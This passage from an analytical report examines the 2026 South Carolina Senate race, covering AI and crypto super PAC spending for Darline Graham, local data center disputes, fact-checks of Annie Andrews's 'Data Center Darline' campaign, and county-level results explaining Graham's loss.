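Axios described Darline Graham as "heavily favored" after the runoff, mainly because of the state's history. South Carolina had not elected a Democratic senator since 1998. Voters had elected only Strom Thurmond and Lindsey Graham to this seat since 1956, according to Ballotpedia's *Primary runoff will determine Lindsey Graham's (R) replacement on August 25* (2026). The seat's Republican record was even longer than the state's, dating to Thurmond's switch from the Democratic Party in 1964.

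In 2020 the Democrat Jaime Harrison became the first Senate candidate to raise more than $100 million, but he still lost to Lindsey Graham by 10 points. Trump won the state by 18 points in 2024. Before Lindsey Graham died, the Cook Political Report and Inside Elections rated the 2026 race Solid Republican, and Sabato's Crystal Ball rated it Safe Republican, according to Ballotpedia's *United States Senate election in South Carolina, 2026 (June 9 Republican primary)*. In such a state, the Republican primary is usually the most important contest, according to News From The States.

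There were already signs that this year might be different. The day after Lindsey Graham's death, Fortune (2026) suggested that a scramble among Republicans could give Andrews an edge. In mid-July Public Policy Polling, a Democratic firm, found an unnamed Republican leading Andrews by 47 percent to 39 percent. When the firm named possible candidates, most were within three points of her. It did not ask about Darline Graham, but in the week before the runoff another Democratic firm, Impact Research, found Darline Graham and Andrews tied at 41 percent, with 13 percent undecided.

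## How much did the AI super PACs spend on Graham, and why on her?

American Mission and Building the Future spent between $3.7 million and $4.8 million to elect Darline Graham. The most likely figure is about $4.1 million, because the widely reported $4.8 million probably includes money from a cryptocurrency group. Even the lowest figure is more than AI super PACs spent on any other candidate in a competitive general election race in 2026. But groups with no particular interest in AI spent much more to help her.

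### When did each group spend its money?

Before Darline Graham became a candidate, American Mission spent $374,286 supporting her brother Lindsey for the same Senate seat, according to Citation Needed. About $305,000 of that paid for ads in the June primary, according to AdImpact's *South Carolina Senate Special Primary Ad Analysis*. As of the day before the August 11 special primary, AdImpact listed no American Mission ads for Darline.

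The group began spending on her in the runoff. Andrews's campaign site *Data Center Darline* (2026) put the total at over $1.1 million in late September, and by early October it had reached $1,194,965.

Building the Future started spending much later, in mid-October, so all its money went to the general election. It reportedly reserved about $1.5 million of advertising at first, and its total reached $2.51 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

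| When | Group | Candidate supported | Amount | Election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 11 | American Mission | Lindsey Graham | $374,286 | June primary and general |
| August to early October | American Mission | Darline Graham | $1,194,965 | Runoff and general |
| August to shortly before the election | American Mission and Fellowship PAC, combined | Darline Graham | $2,291,378 | Runoff and general |
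| Mid-October to November 3 | Building the Future | Darline Graham | About $2.51 million | General |

The amount in the third row includes the amount in the second. It comes from a later version of the Citation Needed tracker, which gives one combined total for American Mission and Fellowship PAC, a crypto super PAC.

The tracker also doesn't separate American Mission's runoff spending from its general election spending, but other figures allow a rough estimate. Outside groups spent at least $5 million supporting Graham in the special primary and runoff, according to States Newsroom's *Here’s what happened to the late Sen. Graham’s leftover campaign dollars* (2026). Two super PACs that had supported her brother spent $3.4 million of this, and MAGA Inc. spent nearly $830,000. If the total was close to $5 million, that leaves about $770,000 for American Mission and all other groups, so at least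 $400,000 of American Mission's $1.19 million came after the runoff.

### Why do the published totals differ?

Three different totals for the AI super PACs' spending on Graham appeared within a week. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026), a Newsweek article, reported $4.5 million on October 30. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported "nearly $4.1 million" on November 4, and Stan reported $4.8 million the next day.

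Late filings could explain a rise from $4.5 million to $4.8 million, since super PACs were still reporting new spending in the last days of the campaign. But they can't explain why White's total, which came out after Newsweek's, is about $400,000 lower, because running totals don't normally fall.

White's total is about $700,000 below Stan's. The money spent on Lindsey Graham can't explain the whole gap either, because American Mission spent only about $374,000 on him. The table below shows different ways of adding up the known amounts.

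| What is counted | Sum | Nearest published total |
|---|---|---|
| American Mission for Darline Graham by early October ($1.19 million) + Building the Future ($2.51 million) | $3.70 million | None |
| The same + American Mission for Lindsey Graham ($0.37 million) | $4.08 million | White, nearly $4.1 million |
| American Mission and Fellowship PAC for Darline Graham ($2.29 million) + Building the Future ($2.51 million) | $4.80 million | Stan, $4.8 million |

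The last sum matches Stan's total, which suggests that the $4.8 million includes Fellowship PAC's crypto money, even though Stan attributes all of it to two super PACs linked to Leading the Future. White's total of $4.1 million in AI money also suggests this. White runs the tracker that showed the combined $2.29 million before the election, and if American Mission had spent all of that, White would presumably have reported $4.8 million. Fellowship PAC probably spent the other $700,000 or so.

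On that reading, American Mission spent about $1.57 million on Darline Graham in all, and the two AI super PACs together spent about $4.1 million. White describes the $4.1 million as money that backed her in the runoff and general election. But adding the money for her brother to American Mission's early October figure gives nearly the same total, as the second row shows. If White did that, the two super PACs spent only about $3.7 million on Darline Graham.

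Newsweek's $4.5 million figure is the hardest to reconstruct. Adding American Mission's spending on Lindsey Graham to White's total gives about $4.45 million, so Newsweek may have included spending on both siblings. Rouhandeh attributes the figure to third-quarter filings, but those can't be the only source because Building the Future reported no spending through September 30.

### Was this the industry's largest general election effort?

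Stan's claim covers only competitive general election races, and it holds up well for those. The part of American Mission's money that went to a Republican runoff strictly shouldn't count. But Building the Future's $2.51 million all went to the general election, and that alone is enough to put the race first among the races White lists.

The next largest sum on that list is the just over $1 million that Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent supporting Republican Mike Rogers in Michigan's Senate race. The same group spent $810,000 on Senator Susan Collins in Maine. Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against a Republican House candidate in North Carolina, and the Public First network spent about $600,000 against one in Colorado.

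Rouhandeh also claims that pro-AI groups spent over three times as much supporting Graham as they spent supporting any other candidate in the country. That comparison excludes groups that favor stricter regulation. By Rouhandeh's count, pro-AI groups had spent over $29 million directly on races, including $18.5 million on Republicans. The $4.5 million for Graham would be about 15 percent of the total and a quarter of the amount spent on Republicans.

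Her share of the general election budget is less clear. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to a WIRED report that Stan cites. If $4.8 million of that went to Graham, her race took nearly half, and most of the money could have gone to safe seats only if the network spent almost nothing on other close races. The figures fit better if WIRED left out the runoff money or Building the Future, or if the true total for Graham was lower.

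The Intercept's figures raise a similar problem. Sledge reported that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. The two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and Leading the Future had spent another $7.4 million on general election races by October 26, a figure Bot Mutiny takes from The Intercept. Five percent of the combined $58.1 million is about $2.9 million, well below the $4.5 million that Newsweek reported for Graham alone a day later. The Intercept presumably counted her runoff money as primary spending, and may also have missed some of Building the Future's last purchases.

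The claim also leaves out a good deal:

- **Primaries.** The two AI networks spent $21.3 million on a single House primary in New York, over four times the highest total for Graham.
- **Safe seats.** Leading the Future spent millions on general election candidates who were very likely to win, though it spread this money over many races.
- **Crypto.** Crypto super PACs spent more than $64 million on Ohio's Senate race and $13.5 million on Nebraska's, by White's count.
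- **Nonprofits.** Rouhandeh's totals don't include 501(c)(4) groups such as Build American AI, which can run ads about data centers without reporting them as support for a candidate.

The crypto comparison matters because Andreessen Horowitz has put large sums into both industries' super PACs. The AI groups' spending on the South Carolina race was their largest in its category, but far from the technology industry's largest. Stan reports, citing White's tracker, that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Graham's race accounts for only 5 or 6 percent of that.

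### What did the ads say?

Spending reports don't include an ad's script, so they can't show whether South Carolinians heard anything about AI or data centers from these groups.

The network's ads in other states, such as American Mission's "MAGA warrior" ad in Texas, often avoided the subject of AI. Koltai, who analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns, notes that distrust of AI crosses party lines, which gives the groups a reason to focus on other issues.

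Trump was also the main subject of the Republican contest in South Carolina. He featured in 59 percent of the broadcast ad airings before the special primary, according to AdImpact, and Graham's ads highlighted his endorsement. American Mission's runoff ads may well have featured him too, judging from the group's habits and the audience.

Building the Future had a more awkward choice because it existed to help candidates who favor data centers. An ad praising Graham for supporting them would have repeated Andrews's main charge against her. An ad about something else might have helped Graham more, but a win would then have been weak evidence of how voters felt about data centers.

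At least one AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, made the argument openly. Its ad in Kansas promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit", according to White. The Republican the group supported lost.

Much of the Republican advertising in South Carolina was about subjects other than AI. In one week in mid-October, Republicans spent $132,500 on television ads about LGBTQ+ issues and $24,000 on ads about the economy. These figures come from The Post and Courier, a Charleston newspaper, as summarized in *Darline Graham Gets $6.6 MILLION From Outside Groups in Campaign Bailout* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article critical of Graham. Before the special primary, Security Is Strength PAC, a super PAC that had supported Graham's brother, used AI-generated content in a pro-Graham ad attacking Russell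 Fry.

### How did the AI money compare with other money in the race?

Graham's own campaign had little money. It raised $1.5 million in the third quarter of 2026 and had just under $610,000 left on September 30, according to The Post and Courier. The AI super PACs spent roughly twice as much on her as she had raised in total by mid-October. Her team said the August primaries left her less time to raise money for the general election.

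Andrews raised about $9.4 million in the same quarter, more than six times as much. States Newsroom reports that she had raised $10.8 million by the end of June, so her total by the end of September was about $20 million. The runoff result increased her donations. Semafor's *‘A path to victory’* reports that Andrews said she raised $1.2 million in the six days after it.

She began the quarter with $4.1 million and ended it with $2.3 million, so she must have spent about $11 million in those three months. That is more than double the highest estimate of what the AI groups spent on Graham in the whole race.

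Graham had help that doesn't appear in her campaign's receipts. After her brother died, his campaign transferred $500,000 to the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's fund for Senate races. His campaign could give hers only $4,000 directly, but a recent Supreme Court ruling lets party committees coordinate their spending with candidates. By August 10, the committee and her campaign had jointly paid for $442,000 in ads, according to AdImpact.

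The technology industry gave far less directly. Andreessen Horowitz, Microsoft, Palantir and one other company, or their executives, gave $34,116, according to Citation Needed.

The larger sums came from super PACs, most importantly Security Is Strength. Folks reports in *S.C. Succession* that the group had pledged $8.5 million for Lindsey Graham's general election campaign against Andrews. Soon after his death, it promised an initial $900,000 to help his sister win the nomination. It also kept the $8.4 million in fall advertising that it had reserved at the end of June, when he was still alive.

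| Who spent | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Security Is Strength and Palmetto Action | Special primary and runoff | $8.2 million: $3.4 million for Graham, $4.8 million against Norman |
| MAGA Inc. | Runoff | Nearly $830,000 |
| All outside groups on Graham's side | Early September to mid-October | $6.6 million: $2.1 million for Graham, $4.5 million against Andrews |
| Democratic-aligned outside groups | By mid-October | $4.6 million: $1.7 million for Andrews, $2.9 million against Graham |
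| American Mission and Building the Future | Runoff and general election | $3.7 million to $4.8 million for Graham |

Palmetto Action, another super PAC, had spent almost all its money helping Lindsey Graham. These two groups spent about twice as much on getting his sister nominated as the AI groups spent on her in the runoff and general election combined. Security Is Strength also paid for most of the $6.6 million that outside groups spent on her side in the six weeks after Labor Day.

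The clean energy industry was also involved in the race. Invest in Tomorrow, a super PAC it funds, announced that it would spend $1 million to defeat Norman because he had fought against clean energy tax credits. Its statement didn't mention Graham. After losing the runoff, Norman told supporters, "We couldn't come up with that much money."

Some of Security Is Strength's funding is as hard to trace as Building the Future's. A nonprofit called American Jobs and Security, which doesn't have to name its donors, gave it $1.3 million in four checks between July 21 and August 5. Security Is Strength's named donors include the hedge fund manager Paul Singer.

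Outside groups spent about $9.9 million on Graham's side in the special primary and runoff and another $6.6 million by mid-October. Building the Future's $2.51 million brings the total to about $19 million, and the AI groups probably accounted for about a fifth of that. Their real share was probably lower, because this total leaves out what other groups spent in the last two weeks. It may also leave out some of the money described in CBS News' early October report, *GOP super PAC pours $5 million into Darline Graham's South Carolina Senate*, because that money doesn't clearly overlap with the other totals.

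The AI money mattered more late in the race. In under three weeks, Building the Future spent more than a third of what all outside groups on Graham's side had spent in the previous six weeks.

### Why did they choose Graham?

American Mission's stated aim is to support Republicans who might vote for a national AI law. Graham had promised to support Trump, whose White House wanted one, but the same could be said of most Republican candidates. Building the Future had a narrower stated aim, to help candidates who support data centers, and Graham stood out on that issue. Before the group's ads began, she had said in public, "We have to have data centers" and "I just said I'm for data centers." The quotes come from the campaign site of her opponent Andrews, who used them against her.

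Observers have been less impressed by her record. Rouhandeh writes that the industry spent the money because it was desperate to keep allies as the public turned against it, not because Graham was "an outstanding champion of the cause." Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counts two other defeated Republican senators as AI "boosters" because of their scores on the magazine's policy scorecard, but groups Graham with them because of the money spent on her.

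American Mission probably supported Darline Graham because it had already supported her brother. The seat still looked safe when it backed him, and spending a modest sum on a powerful senator who was likely to win fits what *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) calls the "back the winners" strategy of crypto super PACs. After he died, his main super PACs moved their support to his sister, and American Mission did the same in the runoff. It may have ended up in a competitive race without seeking one.

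That can't be true of Building the Future, because the race was visibly close by the time its ads started. A poll published on October 19 by the Republican firm Trafalgar Group had Graham ahead by only 49 percent to 46 percent. The New York Times reported on October 26, in a passage quoted by Political Wire, that the data center industry was "pushing to assert its power" and that electing Graham was its first goal. Another reported motive was to show the industry's strength before the 2028 elections.

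A close race suits that purpose better than a safe one. If Graham had won after Andrews spent weeks attacking her over data centers, the industry could have told other politicians that they could support data centers and still win, and that it would pay to defend them. Her shortage of money may also have made her more appealing to back. Building the Future spent about four times what her campaign had in the bank at the end of September, so it could have claimed much of the credit for a win.

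## How did data centers become an issue in the race?

South Carolina's counties were already fighting over data centers when Darline Graham joined the Senate in July 2026. Thirteen of the state's 46 counties passed temporary bans on new projects between January and early October, six of them in September alone, according to *AI data center fights spread from counties to campaign trail* (OToole, 2026). Annie Andrews built a campaign around Graham's statement in a Republican debate that "we have to have data centers" and the money that a super PAC funded by AI investors was spending to elect Graham.

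South Carolina has about 44 data centers, far fewer than main industry hubs such as Virginia (398) and Texas (296), according to an estimate in the Washington Examiner's *Nancy Mace calls for data center construction freeze in South Carolina* (2026). The fiercest disputes are over proposed or unfinished projects.

### The NorthMark project in Spartanburg

NorthMark Strategies and its subsidiary Valara Holdings are turning a former Kohler kitchen and bath factory near Spartanburg into a $2.8 billion computing center. The public first heard of it in early 2025 as "Project Moc-1", a code name for an undisclosed company seeking a county tax break. This account comes from *Concerned Citizens of Spartanburg County v. Valara Holdings, LLC* (2026), a Southern Environmental Law Center complaint that nearby residents later filed in court. County councilman David Britt said at the time that the project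 was "not a data center" and would use no more power than the existing plant. In April 2025 the county approved a fee-in-lieu-of-tax agreement, under which a company pays a negotiated fee instead of ordinary property tax.

The power forecast was far too low. State regulators first approved gas generators that could produce about 50 megawatts. In March 2026 Valara asked to add 11 gas turbines, which would bring the total to about 450 megawatts, according to States Newsroom's *Spartanburg data center not subject to public power plant rules* (2026). More than 600 people came to a public hearing on the turbines in June.

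Opponents then asked the state's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, to step in. South Carolina requires the commission's approval for any "major utility facility" that generates more than 75 megawatts, and the commission had to decide whether a private company's own power plant counts as one, according to Charleston City Paper's *PSC weighs $3B data center fight* (2026). On August 27, two days after Graham won her runoff, the commission ruled that it does not, because Valara will not send power to the public grid. Britt, who had become a commissioner by then, recused himself. Kate Mixson, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, said the ruling would let companies build power plants of any size for their data centers without the commission's oversight.

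The residents' lawsuit, filed on July 6, mainly asks the court to make Spartanburg County treat the project as a major development instead of a minor one. A major development, such as a shopping center or an apartment complex, needs a review by the county's planning commission, with published documents and a public vote, while a minor one, such as a sign or a single house, needs only staff approval. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center, Valara applied for two minor permits, and the first covered only part of what it and the county knew it would build.

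They also asked the judge to halt construction during the case. In mid-September the judge put off a decision, according to *Judge punts decision on Spartanburg data center construction* (Morgan, 2026). Valara says that it is confident in its position and that it has worked closely with state and local authorities.

State regulators approved the turbines on September 18. Some residents had argued that the regulators were underestimating the turbines' formaldehyde emissions, so they adopted a more cautious estimate. They kept the limit at 10 tons a year and refused a request for another round of public comment (S.C. Department of Environmental Services, 2026). Valara must test its actual emissions within 180 days of starting the turbines.

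Opponents in Spartanburg had more success against projects that had not yet broken ground. In February the developer TigerDC withdrew its plan for a $3 billion data center, and the county council unanimously voted down its tax agreements the same day. Council chairman Manning Lynch had just promised no more votes on new data centers until the state set rules for them, according to Spartan Weekly. On August 25, the day of the Republican runoff, county zoning officials turned down another developer, LightHouse.

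But the county's position was less firm than it seemed. On Election Day, the council held a special meeting and advanced three data center agreements worth a combined $5.45 billion (Washington, 2026, *Spartanburg OKs three data center deals at election day meeting*). It scheduled the final vote for November 16.

### Colleton County and the moratoriums

In Colleton County, a rural area of farms and coastal marsh with about 38,600 people, the developer Eagle Rock Partners wants to build a data center project on more than 800 acres. It would be the state's first to need a gigawatt of power, more than twice Valara's planned capacity. Colleton voted for Trump by almost 20 points. Heatmap, an energy news site, uses the county as an example of a wider pattern, having counted 129 contested data centers in Republican-voting areas, most of them rural.

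The Colleton project was first presented publicly at a zoning meeting in December 2025. In *Who will pay to run the Colleton County data center?* (2025), Lynn Teague of the League of Women Voters found the developer's defense of the project unconvincing and called for statewide rules to protect the public. By May 2026 the county council had put the project on hold, according to a Bluffton Today report quoted in the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Data Centers in South Carolina* (2026).

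York County's moratorium stops officials from considering or issuing any land-use approval for a data center while the county studies the effects on resources and neighbors. It does not settle whether the county will eventually accept data centers. The council can extend the moratorium if the studies take longer, according to WRHI's *York County Council Passes Second Reading of $1.5 Billion Biopharma Deal* (2026).

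Counties were enacting moratoriums on data centers partly because the legislature had not passed a bill on them, though State Senator Tom Davis, a Republican, had proposed one. Davis said he understood why counties would refuse new data centers until the state had basic protections in place, according to Blythewood Online's *SC counties are enacting data center moratoriums* (2026).

Some Republicans in South Carolina also opposed data centers. Representative Nancy Mace, the Republican who beat Andrews in 2022, called for a one-year statewide moratorium in May while she was running for governor. She said the state was "not Big Tech's personal power grid" (Office of Rep. Nancy Mace, *Rep. Nancy Mace Calls For One-Year Moratorium On New Data Centers*, 2026). Some of the lesser-known candidates in the August Republican Senate primary also used AI infrastructure against their rivals (Portuondo,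 *Energy politics prominent in big South Carolina Senate primary*, 2026).

### Who pays, and who benefits?

Critics complain that data centers raise electricity bills. When a data center needs more power than the grid can supply, the utility builds new plants and lines, and it can spread the cost across all its customers unless regulators make the data center pay. In the League of Women Voters of South Carolina's *'Who pays?' Critics push back against data centers in South Carolina*, Teague cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that utility costs would rise 6 percent, much of it because of construction for data centers.

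The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which opposes restrictions on data centers, says the evidence does not support the claim that they drive up household bills. Both sides can probably find supporting cases, because the effect on bills depends on the contract between the utility and the data center. Valara is unusual because it will generate its own power. As States Newsroom points out, this means it should not add to demand on the grid or directly raise anyone's bill. Its neighbors will have a power plant nearby, and their main complaints are about noise and air pollution.

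Supporters have a fairly good answer to concerns about water use. The SouthernCarolina Alliance's *South Carolina Should Welcome Data Centers* argues that most modern data centers cool their computers with a sealed loop, which recirculates the same water after the first fill. But Gavin Baker, an investor who published a widely shared case for data centers, thinks governments should require such systems in new projects, which would be unnecessary if developers always installed them.

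The jobs argument is weaker. Building a data center employs many electricians, plumbers and other construction workers, but running one takes few people. The Valara project is supposed to create 27 jobs, about one for every $100 million invested. Data centers create local jobs, but fewer than the industry's advocates claim, according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

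Tax revenue is a better argument. According to Baker, whose case Axios summarizes in *Let data reign*, data centers account for more than half of the local property tax base in Quincy, Washington. How much a South Carolina county gains depends on the deal it makes, since a fee-in-lieu agreement gives up some of the tax to attract the company. Residents can't easily judge a deal the county negotiates under a code name, so the complaints about secrecy and money are closely connected.

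### What did Graham and Andrews say?

Both of the remarks that Andrews used against Graham came from a debate among the Republican candidates. The second, "I just said I'm for data centers," sounds like a reply to someone pressing her for a clearer answer. Andrews's campaign published both without the question or the rest of what Graham said, though it linked to C-SPAN's recording of the debate.

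Graham defended her position by arguing that the industry matters to America's technological competitiveness, according to WSOC TV, which still described her as a supporter of expansion the day after the election. Leading the Future and the White House were making a similar argument. It concerned the country as a whole and gave people in Colleton County no reason why the data center should go there.

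Andrews called for a two-year national pause on data center development to give local officials time to negotiate with what she called "very wealthy, powerful corporations." She also promised local control, saying, "If a community says no, the answer is no."

Those two policies partly conflict, because a national pause would also stop a data center in a county that wanted one. A single senator can't deliver either policy, since county councils and state agencies had made nearly all the decisions that angered people in Spartanburg, and a pause would require an act of Congress. But voters could easily tell the candidates apart on data centers, which was not true of many other subjects because Graham had said so little before July.

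### How accurate was "Data Center Darline"?

By late September, Andrews's campaign had used the nickname for a website, *Data Center Darline*, with a video, a donation button and a page of "receipts" linking to news stories and FEC records. The site's headline included the phrases "tax breaks for Big Tech" and "higher costs for South Carolina." Under the heading "Follow the money", the campaign reported American Mission's spending on Graham and named the people behind it.

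This made American Mission's spending an argument against the candidate it was meant to help. Super PACs have to report their spending within days, so Andrews could cite an official record that grew with each ad the group bought. The site's most serious factual claim does not hold up, though most of the others do.

| Claim on the site | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A pro-AI super PAC spent over $1.1 million on Graham | Accurate. American Mission's total reached $1,194,965 by early October. |
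| Its donors include Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz | Accurate. Their money reached American Mission through Leading the Future. |
| Spartanburg residents sued because they had no meaningful public review | Accurate as a description of the lawsuit, which is not proof that they are right. |
| "Darline's data centers" are already in South Carolina | Misleading. The Spartanburg and Colleton projects both became public before she took office. |
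| One of her first acts as a senator was to support a bill that gave data centers nearly $70 billion in tax breaks | Unsupported. The campaign's links concern a law from 2025. |

The campaign did not name the bill behind its $70 billion claim. Its links lead to articles about tax breaks in 2025 and about the "Big Beautiful Bill", Trump's main tax and spending law. Trump signed that law on July 4, 2025, more than a year before Graham became a senator. Her brother voted for it, so the charge would have made more sense against him. She may have backed a later bill with similar provisions, but the campaign gave no bill number or vote to check. The two measures best known from her first weeks, the Russia sanctions bill and the voting bill that Trump wanted, were about other things.

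It would have been fair to say that Graham supported the 2025 law, but not that she helped pass it. She promised to support Trump's agenda, and her side attacked Ralph Norman during the runoff for at first refusing to vote for the law. The law's main benefit for data centers, which other businesses also get, is that companies can deduct the full cost of equipment at once instead of over several years.

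The campaign added that the tax breaks would raise families' electricity and water bills. The tax breaks could do so only indirectly, by encouraging companies to build more data centers whose costs then fell on other customers. The Valara project, the site's main local example, is the least likely to raise anyone's electricity bill.

The site also called Graham the industry's "puppet", suggesting that the money explained her views, but nothing on the site shows that. American Mission had supported her brother before her and started spending on her only in the runoff, and plenty of Republicans held the same view of data centers without its support. In September, the money was only loosely connected to data centers, because American Mission's stated interest was AI law. The connection became much stronger in mid-October, when the pro-data-center group Building the Future got involved, which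 gave Andrews better evidence than she had when she launched the site.

On October 22, Graham held a news conference in Columbia and accused Andrews of misleading voters with her ads, according to WSOC-TV's *South Carolina Senate race heats up over campaign advertisement disputes* (2026). By then, the nickname had been in use for at least three weeks.

### The same fight in other states

Candidates in both parties had already tried Andrews's method. In Wisconsin, the Republican nominee for governor, Tom Tiffany, was running ads in August against his Democratic opponent, "data center David Crowley". In Wyoming, the Republican Chuck Gray won a House primary after promising to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). By early September, both parties had put millions of dollars into ads attacking data centers,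 according to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (Javaid, 2026).

In Michigan's Senate race, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed wanted state and federal moratoriums on data centers, and the Republican Mike Rogers said "we need to take a pause, probably," according to the Washington Examiner's *Mike Rogers backs data center moratorium*. The AI group Alliance for a Better Future backed Rogers, so a candidate could accept a pro-AI group's help without defending data centers. Graham might have had an easier time if she had done the same.

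Public opinion helps explain why so many candidates moved in the same direction. An Annenberg survey found that 61 percent of Americans opposed building a new data center in their community. Axios reported around the start of September that 54 percent of Republicans were opposed. These figures are national, and South Carolinians may differ, but the moratoriums suggest that local officials there were hearing similar opposition.

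Annenberg asked about a data center in the respondent's own community. A person can oppose that while agreeing with Graham that the country needs data centers somewhere, which the question didn't cover. Andrews's promise to let communities refuse data centers addressed the survey's question almost directly.

Some voters also associated data centers with AI in general. Preston Stegall, a creative professional who voted in Rock Hill, told WSOC TV that he was "avidly opposed to AI and data centers." He was worried about what the technology would do to his work, a concern that a sealed cooling loop or a better electricity contract would not address.

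President Trump made the subject harder for Republicans on August 31, six days after Graham's runoff. He wrote on social media that a community had no reason to oppose data centers unless it wanted to be "backwards and poor," and that communities that wanted to be rich should "let Data Reign." He warned Americans that they would have only themselves to blame if they killed "the Golden Goose." Axios reported that the post confused and frustrated some of his supporters. Build American AI launched its data center campaign the same day, with a gentler message about jobs and lower taxes.

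Republicans in several close races had spent the previous weeks gradually distancing themselves from data centers, and Trump's post made that more awkward for all of them. Graham was less free to change her position than most because she was on video supporting data centers, she owed her nomination largely to Trump, and her main promise to voters was to support his policies.

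## Why did Graham lose, and did the AI money matter?

Darline Graham lost by 91,810 votes, or 4.5 percentage points, the same day the Republican candidate for governor won South Carolina by nearly the same margin. The national swing toward Democrats made her seat competitive, and doubts about her in particular probably explain why she lost. The AI super PACs probably spent too little to save her. Their spending may have lost her some votes by strengthening the "Data Center Darline" attack, but probably not enough to change the result.

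### The result

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Annie Andrews (Democrat) | 1,044,001 | 51.1% |
| Darline Graham (Republican) | 952,191 | 46.6% |
| Kasie Whitener (Libertarian) | 23,585 | 1.2% |
| Mark Hackett (Constitution Party) | 16,811 | 0.8% |
| Write-ins | 4,899 | 0.2% |

Minor candidates didn't decide the race. Graham would still have lost by more than 50,000 votes if everyone who voted for Whitener or Hackett had chosen her. Turnout was over 59 percent of registered voters, a record for a midterm (Schechter, Garcia and Morgan, 2026, *South Carolina voters flip Senate, congressional and SC House seats*).

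Trump won South Carolina by 17.9 points in 2024, and Lindsey Graham won this Senate seat by 10.3 points in 2020 (Silverman and Frank, *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock*). The 2026 margin therefore shifted toward the Democrats by 22 points from the 2024 presidential race and by 15 points from the last election for this seat.

Andrews won with about 67,000 fewer votes (6 percent) than Jaime Harrison, the Democrat who lost in 2020. Darline Graham received about 417,000 fewer votes (30 percent) than her brother did that year. Midterms draw fewer voters than presidential elections, but most of the decline here was on the Republican side.

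Andrews won ten counties that Lindsey Graham had carried in 2020, including Greenville, where more people voted than in any other county. The table compares the Senate result with the 2024 presidential vote in five counties. The 2024 margins, except Colleton's, come from the election data site Akashic.

| Place | 2024 president | 2026 Senate | Shift toward Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spartanburg County | Republican by 33.6 | Republican by 4.7 | 28.9 points |
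| Colleton County | Republican by almost 20 | Democrat by 4.3 | About 24 points |
| Pickens County | Republican by 52.7 | Republican by 29.3 | 23.4 points |
| **Whole state** | Republican by 17.9 | Democrat by 4.5 | 22.4 points |
| Charleston County | Democrat by 5.7 | Democrat by 26.1 | 20.4 points |
| Horry County | Republican by 38.5 | Republican by 21.5 | 17.0 points |

Andrews gained in cities, suburbs and rural areas. Morgan (2026), in *How rural South Carolina voters propelled a Democrat to the Senate*, credits rural voters with much of her success. Graham still led among rural voters by 51 percent to 48 percent in CNN's voter poll, the network's version of an exit poll, but a three-point rural lead leaves a Republican in South Carolina in serious trouble.

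### What did polls and forecasters expect?

In early May, when Lindsey Graham was still the candidate, the forecasting newsletter Inside Elections already rated the seat only "Likely Republican" (Everett, 2026, *Graham’s Democratic opponent hits him on ballroom funding*). Everett wrote that if national groups started moving money into the state, it would be a sign that something had changed. CBS News reported that a Republican super PAC was doing so by early October.

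Ten of 13 forecasters and news organizations that published final ratings slightly favored Graham over Andrews, and the other three called the race a tossup. Inside Elections' final rating was "Tilt Republican", while the Cook Political Report and Sabato's Crystal Ball both had the race at "Lean Republican".

The polls were close throughout the fall. A New York Times/Siena University poll in late October showed the candidates tied at 48 percent. Five final polling averages ranged from Graham ahead by 2.6 points to Andrews ahead by 0.1, and their mean showed Graham leading 46.9 percent to 45.7 percent. Graham's share of the vote almost exactly matched that mean, while Andrews finished more than five points above hers.

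Undecided voters may have chosen Andrews by a wide margin, or pollsters may have misjudged who would vote. A survey conducted in the second half of October by The Citadel, a South Carolina military college, supports the second explanation. Graham led by four points among people the pollsters considered likely to vote, but Andrews led by five among all registered voters. With turnout at a record, the figure for registered voters was much closer to the result.

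After the election, Andrews's campaign said that its October polls had consistently shown her ahead and that it had kept them private to avoid alarming national Republicans.

### Did other Republicans do better?

Graham was the only statewide Republican candidate in South Carolina to lose. The others were on the same ballot, so comparing her with them helps separate her own problems from her party's.

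| Contest | Republican share | Democratic share | Republican margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of state | 53.0% | 47.0% | +6.0 |
| Governor | 51.6% | 47.1% | +4.5 |
| US House, all seven seats | 50.7% | 48.1% | +2.6 |
| State House, all 124 seats | 49.4% | 50.2% | −0.8 |
| US Senate | 46.6% | 51.1% | −4.5 |

Alan Wilson, the new governor, got about 99,000 more votes than Graham. His margin was 13 points below Trump's in 2024, and hers was 22 points below. By that measure, 13 points of the swing against her, or about 60 percent, were common to both Republicans, and the other nine were specific to the Senate race. The estimate depends on the comparison, since she ran 7 points behind her party's House candidates and more than 10 behind its secretary of state. All three gaps are larger than the 4.5 points she lost by, so an average Republican would probably have held the seat.

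Many people must have voted for both Wilson and Andrews. WSOC TV's *Split-ticket voting emerges as key factor in South Carolina’s historic Senate race* (2026) quotes one who had never voted for a Democrat in a statewide election. He called voting for Andrews "a difficult decision" and gave Graham's candidacy as the main reason. Andrews also carried five of the state's seven congressional districts, including three that elected Republicans to the House.

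Results elsewhere make the national swing look more important. Democrats flipped eight Senate seats in states that Trump had carried in 2024. Scott Colom won one of them in Mississippi, another Deep South state, which Trump had carried by an even wider margin than South Carolina. Mississippi is an imperfect comparison, though, because a larger share of its voters are Black, and Black voters in the South mostly support Democrats.

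These comparisons can't show which feature of the Senate race made the difference. The nine-point gap between Graham and Wilson reflects her weaknesses and Andrews's strengths, as well as the quality of Wilson and his opponent as candidates. Some voters angry with Trump may have punished a senator, who votes on his agenda, but not a governor. If data centers hurt every Republican on the ballot, that damage would appear in the shared swing, not in the gap.

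### Turnout, Trump and the cost of living

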